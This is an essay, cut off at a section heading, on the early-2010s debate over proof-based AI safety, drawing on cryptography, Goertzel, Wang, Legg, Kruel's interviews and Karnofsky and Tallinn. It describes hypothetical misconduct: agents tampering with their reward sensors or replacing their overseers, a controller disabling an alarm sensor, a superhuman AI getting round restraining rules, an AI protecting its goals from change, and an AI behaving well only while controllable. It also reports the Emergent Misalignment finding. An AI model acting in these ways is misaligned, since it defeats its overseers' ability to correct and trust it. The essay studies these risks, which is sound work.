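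The general case may be worse, because some of the terms have no agreed meaning. *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, a Less Wrong post, describes somebody who builds an impregnable fortress and then meets an AI with an extremely convincing but wrong philosophical argument. If the argument persuades him to give up his goals in favour of the AI's, it is unclear whether he has kept his property rights. A definition of security that covered such cases would need an account of the owner's goals, and the institute had classed that as a philosophical problem.

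### What happened to proofs in cryptography

Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory, was among those who raised this objection, and Karnofsky quoted him in a 2012 post on Less Wrong. Dai feared that someone would prove a design safe, and that the proof or the formal definition of safety would then turn out to be wrong. He wrote that this happened a lot in cryptography, even after decades of research into how to do such proofs. He thought proving an AGI friendly would be harder, probably much harder, and that nobody would have decades to refine the technique.

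Dai recommended *Provable Security in the Real World*, a 2011 review by Degabriele, Paterson and Watson, who warned that attackers may exploit whatever a formal analysis leaves out. Paterson and Watson had already helped to break a version of SSH that had a security proof. SSH is the standard protocol for logging in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection. In 2002 Mihir Bellare and colleagues had proposed small changes to the protocol in *Authenticated encryption in SSH*, and had proved that the changed versions met strong definitions of privacy and integrity. In 2009 Albrecht, Paterson and Watson described an attack on the ordinary protocol in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*. The attack would also work on one of the versions with a proof, if programmers implemented it in the natural way.

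SSH sends data in packets. The first four bytes of a packet give its length, and the sender encrypts them with the rest. The packet ends with a short code, made with a secret key, that lets the receiver detect tampering. The receiver can't check the code until the whole packet has arrived, and it has to decrypt the length to know when that is. The attack exploits this order.

1. The attacker records an encrypted block from somebody's connection and sends it again as the first block of a new packet.
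2. The server decrypts the block, takes its first 32 bits for a length, and waits for that much data.
3. The attacker feeds in random data, a block at a time, until the server reports that the code at the end is wrong.
4. The amount of data that it took reveals the 32 bits.
5. In SSH's usual mode of encryption, what a block decrypts to depends also on the encrypted block before it. The attacker has seen both the old neighbour and the new one, corrects for the difference, and has 32 bits of the original message.

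The attack was hard to use. OpenSSH, which ran more than 80 per cent of SSH installations, rejected implausible lengths, so the attack recovered 32 bits only about once in 262,000 attempts, and each failure ended the connection. A variant that recovered 14 bits worked about once in 16,000 attempts. In trials on the unmodified program, Albrecht and colleagues recovered 14 bits several times but never 32 in the time they had. They thought the danger was greatest for software that reconnects automatically and sends the same password each time.

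Albrecht and colleagues found no error in the proof and blamed the model. The model that Bellare and colleagues used leaves out the packet length, and its receiver gives the same error message for every failure. Three of the other versions with proofs did resist the attack. Albrecht and colleagues recommended them as remedies, but warned that resisting this attack did not prove them secure against others of the same type. Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, then proved one of the three secure in a model that included the relevant features of SSH and OpenSSH. But designers kept adding new encryption algorithms to SSH, and with three widely used modes an attacker can now delete packets from the start of a connection without either end noticing.

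Cryptographers could repair SSH because its failures were public and did only modest damage, and because it stayed in use while they worked. Dai's remark about decades depends on this, as does Karnofsky's main addition to it, that complex plans usually fail when nobody can learn from trying them. Karnofsky thought Dai had understated the risks. The formula might not express the values the programmers had in mind, or it might express them perfectly and the values might be disastrous in a way nobody had foreseen. Or the formula might be fine but the AI's picture of the world wrong, and the error might come to light only after the AI had changed its surroundings a good deal.

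Someone on Less Wrong asked Dai whether proofs that an algorithm is correct fail less often than proofs that a cipher is unbreakable. He agreed that they do, because people can test an algorithm and so seldom try to prove something false about one, and because a correct algorithm is easier to define than a secure system. He thought friendliness was harder than security both to test and to define.

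His answer leaves more room for the Löbian work than he seems to have noticed. "The successor has the same goal as its parent" is a statement about two programs, and people can define it about as precisely as correct sorting. "The goal is a good one" has all the problems of cryptography and more. The comparison is therefore a strong objection to trying to prove an AI friendly, but a much weaker one to trying to prove only that a rewrite preserves the goal.

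Cryptographers did not agree that such failures discredited their proofs. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had argued that the theorem-proof method is often of limited relevance to cryptography, which Goldreich's *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) called "utterly wrong". More moderate defenders kept the practice but gave up the name "security proof". *In defense of Provable Security* (2013), written by a cryptographer, explains that most "security proofs" are really reductions, which show that breaking the scheme is at least as hard as solving some other problem that everyone hopes is hard.

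### What mathematicians and logicians said

Few mathematicians or logicians publicly doubted the work's relevance in these years. Those who looked at the institute's results mostly discussed whether they were correct. Baez wrote about the draft on probabilities on Google+ and his blog. He asked Yudkowsky probing questions about risk in an interview, but he did not argue that the mathematics was irrelevant. He later commented on *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer Parts 2 and 3* that the interview had helped him decide to do something new that used mathematics, and not environmentalism in the usual sense.

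Yudkowsky told Baez that about 95 per cent of the difficulty would lie in working out which theorem was true and worth proving, and that the proofs themselves would not be deep. Baez sympathised, and quoted the control theorist Jan Willems on mathematicians' habit of valuing difficulty for its own sake. If Yudkowsky was right, the institute would learn least from mathematicians who checked its proofs. It would have learned more from their opinions on whether the theorems were the right ones, but hardly any mathematician offered one.

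The comments under the 2013 post on probabilities show the same pattern. The sharpest pointed out that the main theorem, as stated in the draft, was trivial, because a system that gave every sentence a probability of 0 or 1 would satisfy it. The statement was missing a mark, and the proof did establish the stronger claim that was intended. This was a harmless case of what Dai feared, since four able people had missed an error in a short draft until an outside reader noticed it. Two commenters did raise the question of relevance. One found the work mathematically interesting but could not see that it mattered for AI safety. The other was impressed, but remarked that an AI that is not well designed for improving itself is a lot less scary. On that view, solving the Löbian obstacle might do harm by helping people build the dangerous kind of machine.

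A different kind of doubt came from a blogger who had argued for years that AI needs more expressive logics. By Tarski's theorem, any AI's language lacks the concept of truth in that language, and the blogger had complained about this to a mailing list of AGI researchers. In 2010 the blogger tentatively withdrew the complaint and broadly approved of several AGI projects that had done nothing about the problem. *Where is AI Headed?* (2013), a later post on the same blog, conceded that in some ways the field was moving away from expressive logic altogether. People who build systems without such logics may never encounter the paradoxes in the form that logicians know. A learning system that can reason about arithmetic and its own code can still represent the sentences that Löb's proof needs, but it need not act only on proofs.

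### What the institute claimed for proof

MIRI's post of October 2013 gave examples that supported most of Dai's case. It began with Michael Rabin, who showed in 1979 that decrypting messages in his system without the key is as hard as factoring a large number, which nobody has proved to be hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen, a possibility that Rabin's formal requirements had left out. Proofs usually also leave out the power a computer draws and the radiation it gives off, both of which attackers have used to break ciphers. Some proofs are also mistaken. In 2007 Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published a signature scheme with a four-page proof of its main security theorem, and two years later another group easily broke the scheme and exposed an error in the proof.

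MIRI concluded that no AGI could ever be "provably friendly" in the strongest sense, because nobody can be certain that a formal specification covers everything people care about, or that a long proof contains no error. MIRI added that specifying friendliness seems much harder than specifying security, because it takes a good deal of philosophy, which humans are notoriously bad at. Its staff said they tried to avoid the phrase and had found no case of Yudkowsky using it. A year later, a reader pointed to several passages where Yudkowsky had used different wording that could have given people that impression. In 2008 he had written of "provably correct Friendly AI", and of a mind that modifies itself with "deterministic precision".

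The remaining claim was that, other things being equal, a proof gives more confidence than testing alone, and that one would want as much confidence as possible in a self-improving AGI. MIRI did not expect to verify a whole AGI, and suggested that engineers might design only the top layer of control to make proofs about it feasible. In the power station, they would prove things about the part that approves rewrites and use ordinary testing for the part that predicts temperatures. This is a sensible design, and it answers the worry about computing time fairly well.

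MIRI's slogan in the post was that a system its makers had proved correct might work, and one they hadn't proved correct "definitely won't work". The post argues at length for the first half of this but hardly at all for the second. Almost all the software in use has no proof behind it, and much of it works. One could argue that an AGI is different because it gets no second chance, but that leaves open whether only proof can give enough confidence. Steinhardt, for one, made a case for statistical guarantees that same month.

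By August 2014 MIRI was using the difficulty of verification as a reason to begin early. MIRI (2014) wrote that an AI that acts by itself in arbitrary domains looks particularly hard to verify, and that verifying it will become harder if AI methods grow more efficient and more opaque. This is a persuasive argument for urgency, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the Löbian obstacle and, say, research on making opaque methods easier to inspect.

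### Exploratory engineering

In its fullest answer to the modelling objection, MIRI gave up the idea that its models had to resemble the final machine. This was *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (2014), by Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. They took the term "exploratory engineering" from Eric Drexler, who used it for the study of devices that known physical law permits but nobody can yet build. The article appeared in the September issue of *Communications of the ACM*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2014) called the most-read peer-reviewed publication in computer science.

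There were good precedents for applying theoretical work to real machines. Scientists worked out the implications of physical law for spaceflight well before Sputnik. Alan Turing described what mechanical computers could and could not do several years before anyone built one. In 1973 Butler Lampson used theoretical models to identify the "confinement problem" in computer security, which later researchers took up.

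Muehlhauser and Hibbard's own example was AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable way the universe might be, gives simpler possibilities more weight, updates those weights as it observes, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, but versions that assume a finite world are computable in principle, and they based their argument on those. AIXI has no axioms about pumps and instead starts out uncertain and learns, so two of the four gaps are much narrower for it than for the proof-based agent.

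Researchers had already used the model to find some problems. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed in 2011 that several kinds of AIXI-like agent will seize control of their own inputs. If the station's controller were such an agent, rewarded whenever the thermometer read low, it would tamper with the thermometer. Daniel Dewey showed that such agents will replace the people who hand out rewards with something more reliable. Both problems had possible remedies. Hibbard found conditions under which an agent leaves its inputs alone, mainly that it has a utility function defined on its internal model of the world instead of a reward. Dewey proposed agents that begin without knowing what to value and learn it from evidence that their designers specify.

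A result about AIXI can warn even a sceptical engineer who is not building a reward-maximising controller. But Muehlhauser and Hibbard's analogy with rocketry is weaker than it looks. Every rocket obeys the same mechanics, so calculations made before Sputnik held for Sputnik, but no comparable law covers all possible AI systems. A result about AIXI applies to another agent only as far as that agent also maximises reward over a learned model of the world, and Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledged that some experts thought AIXI a poor route to human-level AI.

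Their article also gives little support to the work that doubters had singled out. None of its examples involves Löb's theorem, proof-based agents or Newcomb-like problems. The thermometer example is persuasive because it starts from a feature that real systems plainly have, a reward that arrives through a sensor, and shows how it leads to a bad outcome. The Löbian work starts from an agent that approves successors only on the basis of proof, and nobody was building such an agent in 2014.

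### What verification has reached since

Dai had two fears, and one of them, a wrong proof, has become much easier to deal with. A computer checked every step of the 2026 results by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues on programs that read each other's code. This kind of check might well have caught the missing mark in the 2013 draft, because a checker accepts a proof only if it proves the exact statement it is given. It doesn't test whether that statement is the one that matters.

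Engineers have also verified properties of real learning systems, mostly small ones. For a neural network that labels images, they can sometimes prove that the label of a particular picture will stay the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a chosen amount. This is a theorem about the actual network, and it doesn't require the network to contain a statement of its goal. But it uses small pixel changes as a substitute for changes a person would overlook, and a person may overlook a sticker on a road sign even though it changes a few pixels by a large amount. The computation also grows quickly with the size of the network. For the large language models that companies now use as agents, engineers have no method that proves much about overall behaviour, and no agreed statement of safe behaviour to prove.

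## What builders of general AI objected

People trying to build AGI mostly agreed that it could be dangerous, but they objected to the institute's approach of developing a theory of safety before building the machine. They thought nobody could make a kind of machine safe without understanding roughly how it worked, and around 2010 nobody understood how an AGI would work. A theory of safety, they believed, would have to come from experiments with early, fairly weak systems.

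On this view, a proof about an idealised agent could be sound and still describe a kind of machine that nobody ends up building. Karnofsky raised a similar worry in 2011, telling Tallinn, according to GiveWell's transcript, that new tools might well make the institute's work moot before an AGI existed. But Karnofsky was deciding whether the work deserved funding, while the builders had projects of their own that some of the institute's supporters wanted them to stop.

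### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel ran the AGI company Novamente. In 2008 Novamente and the institute put up seed money for OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. He was the institute's Director of Research for a while, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there, and he was still an adviser in 2010. When he then wrote about his current project on his blog, many people influenced by the institute commented that creating an AGI without a proof of its friendliness was much the same as killing everybody.

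Goertzel (2010) answered on 29 October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, an essay that IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, also carried. The "Scary Idea" was his name for the belief that anyone who makes progress towards AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AGI might wipe out humanity in the worst case. What he disputed was "highly likely". He had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for it, so he put one together himself:

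1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human-like values might quickly drift into having little respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely. It would improve itself over and over and become vastly more intelligent, with little hope of anyone stopping it.
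4. A hard takeoff is highly likely to produce a machine that doesn't respect people's right to exist, unless it starts from a provably friendly design.

Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible and doubted the other three. He thought human values were fairly robust, because they have changed a great deal over history and already take many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely before some AGI had obviously shown the intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He had no strong opinion on how a takeoff would turn out if it began from an AGI that seemed friendly but had not been proven so. He thought the outcome would depend on features of the AGI that people would identify over years of experiment.

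The institute's work on proofs depends most on the claim that only a proved design can start a takeoff safely. Someone could accept everything else on the list and still think that careful testing, or a design that people can inspect, would be enough.

On Less Wrong, a commenter thought that Goertzel had misunderstood the worry about fragile values. The commenter was concerned about the difficulty of getting roughly human values into a machine, more than the chance that they might drift, and thought that most AGI programmers underestimate this difficulty and reach for hacky solutions. This is a better version of the claim, and the robustness of human values over history doesn't answer it. Goertzel partly answered it elsewhere in the essay. He thought that people grasp values mostly through practice and empathy, and that an AGI would best learn them by living among people, though he admitted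 that this process doesn't lend itself to guarantees.

### What "provably" could mean

Goertzel also complained that the institute's supporters rarely explained the word "provably". A mathematical proof applies to the real world only given some assumptions. He suggested that "provably non-dangerous AGI" could therefore mean, at most, an AGI whose safety follows from mathematics together with assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. He wondered whether that party would be most of the world's scientists or the institute itself.

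It's a good question, since the power station's operator and the people living next door may disagree about which estimates of the pumps are good enough. Goertzel's other example is weaker. A proof about a physical computer assumes current physics, and he pointed out that physicists might revise it. They have done so several times, with little effect on what engineers can predict about an ordinary machine, and a proof seems much more likely to go wrong because a pump fails to start.

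Goertzel had tried to design a provably safe system himself, called GOLEM, which was meant to keep its original goals while rewriting itself. He thought it was closer to a provably friendly AI than anything the institute had made public, but it needed far too much computing power to be built. He strongly suspected that this was not a coincidence, and that any system with a high level of general intelligence on realistic hardware would have to be unpredictable in some fundamental way.

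The institute's researchers agreed with part of this, since their Vingean principle assumed unpredictable successors. But it can be possible to prove something about all of an AI's actions without predicting each one. For example, an engineer can prove that a strong chess program will make only legal moves, even though nobody can say in advance which ones it will choose. Goertzel would need to show that the unpredictability extends to the property people care about, such as whether the AI keeps its goals. He based his case for this on neuroscience, his own design work and a strong suspicion.

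Goertzel's alternative was to build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot maids, and study their ethics as well as their cognition. Researchers would use the data to work towards a solid theory, and humanity could then decide to go ahead, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone and prevent disasters. He understood why his critics could not accept this plan. If they were right about takeoff, one of the toddlers might turn itself into something that destroys humanity while the researchers were still collecting data.

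### The dialogue of 2012

Muehlhauser, who by then ran the institute, discussed the essay with Goertzel in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). Goertzel was now more impatient with the argument from random minds. He recalled a guest lecture that Anna Salamon of the institute gave in 2010, in a course he and his father taught at Rutgers University. By his account, she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random would almost certainly be unfriendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He planned to build a roughly human-like AGI with goals that looked friendly, which people would raise with care and bring into society. Then, he said, she fell back on the argument that the stakes were so high that it was better to be safe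 than sorry.

He asked the institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser replied publicly that the idea was a common view at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to try to formalise the arguments, then write up clear ones for whatever he still believed.

The institute was working towards proofs because of a danger that might be real, but that it had not yet argued for in a form critics could check. Goertzel suspected that the argument was missing because it had huge holes, while Muehlhauser blamed a lack of time. Less Wrong readers thought that the argument was simple and had been stated often enough. In one reader's summary, an AI that understands itself will fix its goals permanently, and unless those goals happen to include everything people value, it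 will use its power to bring about something horrible.

In the same dialogue, Muehlhauser treated the laws of probability and decision theory as the ideal for any reasoner, human or machine. Goertzel replied that the standard arguments for that ideal don't apply to a mind with limited computing power. One of them, for instance, assumes that every way of reaching a conclusion gives the same estimate of its probability, and a mind would need unlimited time to ensure that. Muehlhauser said that finite minds could still approximate the ideal, and that science worked better than faith because it came closer. Goertzel answered that no theorem identifies the best way to reason when resources are very short, so the belief that it must resemble probability theory was an act of faith.

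He was right that the theorem was missing, and MIRI's work on logical induction four years later was partly an attempt to fill that gap.

Goertzel also doubted that a very intelligent system could be driven strictly by explicit goals. Pursuing explicit goals takes much more computation than other kinds of intelligent processing, so real systems would probably rely partly on processes that don't follow explicit goals, and their aims might drift as a result. A theorem about an agent that checks every action against a formula G wouldn't describe an AGI like that. He conceded that he had no rigorous argument for this, but the institute, which paid people to think about the question full-time, had none for the opposite view either.

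Goertzel also gave a weaker reason. He suspected that a superintelligence would never settle on a goal such as reshaping every molecule into Mickey Mouse, because the goal was out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser could not tell what this meant. Goertzel made a more sober version of the argument in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012). The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, and Goertzel asked which combinations were likely in practice. He thought that an AI with a goal as simple as calculating the digits of pi would probably end up pursuing something else, though a commenter observed that plenty of intelligent people have devoted themselves to pi.

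Muehlhauser's most useful reply concerned rules that designers might build into an AGI to restrain it. He wrote that an intelligent system makes plans to achieve its goals, so a superhuman one would see that it could do better by getting round the rules. This is a reason to distrust experiments on weak systems, since a rule might hold in an artificial toddler only because the toddler is not clever enough to get round it. Goertzel answered that "optimising" was a human concept that might describe a superhuman mind about as well as a dog's idea of eating and mating describes a person. If so, it is hard to see how anybody could predict such a mind's behaviour from that of artificial toddlers either.

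Goertzel ended by remarking that in a democracy, a rough intuition is often enough to start a large project, but stopping somebody else's takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This is a fairly accurate description of how societies behave, but it isn't evidence that such a project is safe.

### Wang on machines that learn their goals

Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, based his objection on a more definite theory. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), he defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. A machine intelligent in this sense has to act before it has learned everything relevant or thought through everything it knows. It begins with the goals its designers gave it and derives new ones from them using beliefs it formed from experience.

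Suppose the controller of the power station starts with the goal of never overheating, and learns that an alarm sounds whenever the reactor gets too hot. It may derive the goal of keeping the alarm silent. With unlimited time it would notice that silencing the alarm doesn't cool the reactor, but with little time it may pursue the new goal and one day leave a sensor switched off. An identical controller at another station, where the alarm often failed, might never form that goal.

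Wang's main objection was that an adaptive system's behaviour depends on its experience, which its designers cannot fully control, so they cannot guarantee its safety in advance. He compared designing a "safe AI" to requiring parents to give birth only to babies who will never become criminals. He also argued that even if its goals never changed, a system with limited knowledge could do damage in a new situation out of ignorance. He regarded any claim that an AGI is safe as an empirical conclusion, which evidence can strongly support but nobody can prove like a theorem. Designers might get their guarantee by fixing a system's goals, knowledge and resources, but he thought the result would be an ordinary computer without intelligence.

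A system's dependence on experience doesn't by itself rule out proofs about it. A sorting program's output depends on its input, but programmers can still prove that it sorts every possible list. The proof Yudkowsky had described to Baez, that a rewrite keeps the same utility function, is of this kind. Wang's more damaging claim was that the original goals may stop dominating the system's decisions. Somebody could then correctly prove that the goal "never overheat" was still in the controller's memory, even though the controller was mainly acting to keep the alarm quiet.

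Muehlhauser replied with another of Bostrom's arguments, that an agent has a reason to protect its final goals from change because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. This argument works for an agent that consults its final goals when it decides whether to alter itself, but Wang was describing a machine that may not. He had already told Muehlhauser that AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, was not intelligent by his definition, and that what the institute wrote about AIXI hardly applied to his own system, NARS, or to most other AGI projects. Two years later Muehlhauser and Hibbard were still basing arguments on AIXI.

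Muehlhauser had a better reply to Wang's claim that safety research must wait for AGI. He had published a list of open problems, most of which researchers could work on without knowing how to build an AGI. For example, nobody can tell an AGI to do what people want without knowing what people want, and philosophers and AI researchers could start on that immediately. This is a good argument for starting early on human values, but it gives less support to the problems the institute chose to concentrate on a year later, since the Löbian obstacle depends a good deal on how the AGI reasons. Muehlhauser conceded that Friendly AI looked impossible at the time, but said that hard problems often do before somebody has a few key insights.

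Wang proposed that researchers educate "baby AGIs" by controlling their experience, especially in their early years, and learn how to do this mostly by interacting with them. One reader objected that people are terrible at educating children, who routinely grow up to be awful, and that if Wang was right, this seemed a reason not to build AGI at all. Another reader answered that children on average grow up to be average people, and that an AGI would only have to do as well. Somebody then asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

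### Legg's answers and Kruel's questions

Kruel, a Less Wrong member who posted as XiXiDu, wanted to know what academics thought of these ideas. LessWrong's *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* dates his interviews to 2011–2013. He emailed people he called "noted experts", asked each a short list of questions, and published the answers with their permission. The most interesting answers came from Shane Legg, who had worked with Hutter on theoretical models of superintelligent machines. Legg had also co-founded the AI company DeepMind, which was about a year old at the time of the interview, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*.

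Kruel asked Legg whether it was important to work out how to make AI provably friendly before attempting to build AGI. Legg called this a chicken and egg problem. He said researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, and certainly not on how a human-level AI would work, and he asked how they could then make it safe. He thought people could usefully consider some theoretical issues, but that any abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

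Legg's doubts about theory are hard to attribute to a lack of concern about the danger. He gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028 and ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked how likely human extinction was within about a year of human-level AI, he said "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. He also thought the problem needed much more money.

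A reader replied that understanding AGI is different from trying to build it. Researchers could study a range of possible designs, verify that the range was safe, and only then explore within it. They would first have to describe the range well enough to verify anything about it, and Legg doubted that they could.

The other answers are harder to interpret. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) counts 37 people but does not give the number Kruel wrote to, so the response rate cannot be worked out from it. Kruel did not draw a sample, and told readers that he wrote to influential people partly so that they would at least have heard of the risks. He also offered to write to anyone readers thought important. MIRI later used predictions from 27 of the interviews, and AI Impacts classes 10 of those people as AGI researchers, 13 as other AI researchers, one as a futurist and three as none of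 these. LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* lists the mathematician Gowers, the historian Richard Carrier and Abram Demski, who later co-wrote *Understanding Trust*, among those interviewed.

Twenty people gave full answers on when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Their median dates were 2025 for a 10 per cent chance, 2035 for 50 per cent and 2070 for 90 per cent. Most seem to have found it implausible that AI would cause human extinction. Brandon Rohrer put the chance below 1 per cent, Tim Finin at one in a thousand, and Pat Hayes at zero, calling the idea ludicrous. But Michael Dyer was certain that people would lose their dominance, and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" kept some of them around.

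Kruel changed his question, which made the answers less useful for understanding the dispute over proof. Readers had told him that researchers would not know what "provably friendly" meant, and one reader admitted not knowing either, after reading several relevant posts. He explained in the comments on *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* that he had rewritten the question to ask how important it was to research the risks before building an AI that could radically modify itself. The new question was fairer to people unfamiliar with the subject, but someone could answer "very" and still think Löb's theorem was irrelevant to that research. One answer to the original wording compared the demand for proof to requiring proof, from a person's DNA, that they could never commit a sin, and forbidding babies to be born until they could supply it.

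It is unclear how much thought the researchers put into their answers. A respondent at the University of Memphis asked Kruel to warn readers that the answers were half-baked and off the top of the head. Many of the researchers also seem not to have known the institute's arguments, so their confidence that nothing would go wrong is weak evidence against those arguments. But their doubt that a learning system's good behaviour could be proved in advance came from knowledge of their own field.

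### Learning from early systems

People at the institute had a practical reason not to wait for early systems. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript of the October 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky held that a project had to be designed with safety in mind from the start, and saw little hope of fixing an arbitrary AGI project late on. If a team discovers just before finishing that its controller has learned the wrong goals, and those goals are spread across millions of numbers nobody can interpret, there may be no part to replace, and the team will be under pressure to finish. Others added that an AI with bad goals might behave well for as long as people could still control it, so good results from early experiments would be very weak evidence that it was safe.

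The builders were closer to the truth about how AI would develop. In December 2011 Legg predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, mostly learned rather than programmed. Nothing quite like it existed by then, but Gato, which DeepMind released in 2022, came fairly close. Today's large language models learn from enormous amounts of text, and their developers then train them further towards the behaviour they want, without a formula for the models' goals. This is much more like Wang's education than like a proof. One of the main methods for this further training came from experiments with weak systems. In 2017 Legg, Amodei, Christiano and others taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short clips looked better, and companies later used the same approach on chat assistants.

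But neither Goertzel's OpenCog nor Wang's NARS became the basis of these systems, so the builders' own designs were not a reliable guide either. Goertzel hoped for a solid theory before anyone built something much stronger, but that theory has not arrived, and companies have kept building stronger systems.

*Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, gives some support to both sides. They further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that answers requests for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful answers about a fifth of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the requests in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a security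 class.

Wang would have expected this result, since a small change in experience altered the system's behaviour far outside the lessons. It also supports Goertzel's case for experiment, because a theorem about agents with explicit goals would hardly have predicted it. But if a narrow lesson about code can change how a model talks about humanity, education seems a poor way to guarantee safety.

The result is mixed evidence on Yudkowsky's worry about late repairs. Further training on a finished model can evidently change its general conduct, as a late repair would have to, but here the change was unintended and for the worse. The researchers could also see that something had gone wrong because the model answered their questions openly, which a more capable system with bad goals might have a reason not to do.

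## GiveWell's objection that the theory would prove irrelevant

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell thought a theory of AI safety written in advance would probably be useless even if it was correct, because he expected people to have much better tools for thinking about the subject by the time anybody could build an AGI. He made this argument first in conversation with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who supported the Singularity Institute, and then in a long post on Less Wrong.

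### The conversation with Tallinn

Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone on 10 May 2011, with Dario Amodei on the call, and then argued by email until late June (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky asked whether the institute had produced papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn knew little of its research and thought its most important contribution, by far, was pointing out the problem. He hoped for tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it departed from expected behaviour, but granted that their value was hard to judge because nobody knew when anyone would need them. Karnofsky said this was exactly his issue. He compared the work to designing Facebook before anyone used the Internet, or even before anyone had built a computer.

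The comparison fits early designs better than early general results. Turing's results on what computers cannot do apply to the machines that run Facebook, but trying to design the site in the 1930s would have been wasted effort. Löb's theorem is more like Turing's results, since it will hold for any future system that reasons in a strong enough formal logic. The constructions for getting around it are closer to designs, because they are useful only if somebody builds an agent that acts on proofs.

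Tallinn put the probability of people dying in an AGI disaster at 10% or more. He felt like someone with a terminal disease, for whom doing nothing would be much worse than starting at the wrong time. That's a good reason to do something about AI, but a patient also needs some reason to think that a particular treatment might work. Amodei made roughly this point when Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply at all to what actually happened. There might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what people imagined, and the steps they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Karnofsky added that people who know so little about bombs that their ideas don't help the bomb squad should work on something else.

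Karnofsky expected the work to be wasted mainly because later researchers would have better tools. In any field, he thought, a person working with a computer would surpass unaided people before a computer could do so alone. If that is true of the study of intelligence, researchers with new tools will be able to repeat everything the institute has done, and go well beyond it, before an AGI exists. As an example he suggested a "philosopher AI" that was superhuman only at philosophy. By June he had turned this into a general rule that people who develop knowledge useful only in the very distant future are probably wasting their time, because somebody will have a far more efficient way of producing it by then. He meant distant in technology more than in years. Tallinn gave AGI at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within two decades, and Karnofsky did not find this unreasonable, but he expected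 many revolutionary but narrower systems to come first.

Tallinn replied that nobody should count on such a team appearing unless they could plausibly explain how it would come about. In his experience, narrow AI developers were usually unaware of the safety questions, and those who knew of them had often heard of them through the institute. His reply is reasonable, because a tool that could settle the questions would be of little use if nobody thought to ask them. But it supports the institute's efforts to spread the questions more than its attempts to answer them.

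In a brief exchange about decision theory, Tallinn said that harmful side effects would be very hard to rule out in a system that could rewrite its own source code. For that reason, he said, the institute was working on a reflectively consistent decision theory, one that an AI would not choose to replace. Karnofsky said this added another assumption, since the work would matter only if a superintelligent machine both appeared more or less overnight and got there by rewriting its own code.

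In his emails he described an AGI that would do no such thing. It would work like Google Maps:

1. It works out from the user's request what the user wants.
2. For each possible action, it predicts the outcome from a large, fixed body of data.
3. It scores each outcome by how well it meets the request.
4. It reports the action with the best score, and lets the user explore the likely consequences.

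Tallinn was worried about the prediction step, which he thought might hide most of the problems of AGI. He also pointed out that a trivial "master program" could make such a system more dangerous by repeatedly querying it for the data to send to the Internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sending that data. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a program would probably be easy, and that the system would be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands. But he did not see how research on friendliness would help, since greedy or malicious owners would not use it, and owners who had good intentions and let other people keep a check on them would be safe without it.

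In his last summary, Tallinn said Karnofsky was at least 99 per cent confident that the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, would have no side effects, and would not be used to create an AGI of another kind. Tallinn himself put the probability that all three were true below 10 per cent because there were "too many ANDs", and probably below 1 per cent once he weighed other evidence. Karnofsky answered that this was not exactly his position, though perhaps close enough.

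The summary left out most of his case. He thought three things could each make the institute's work useless: better narrow tools, a first AGI that worked like Google Maps, or the discovery that everyone had been thinking about the subject in the wrong way. If each had an independent 50% chance of happening, the work would matter about one time in eight. Tallinn's multiplication reduced the probability of only one of the three.

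### The post of May 2012

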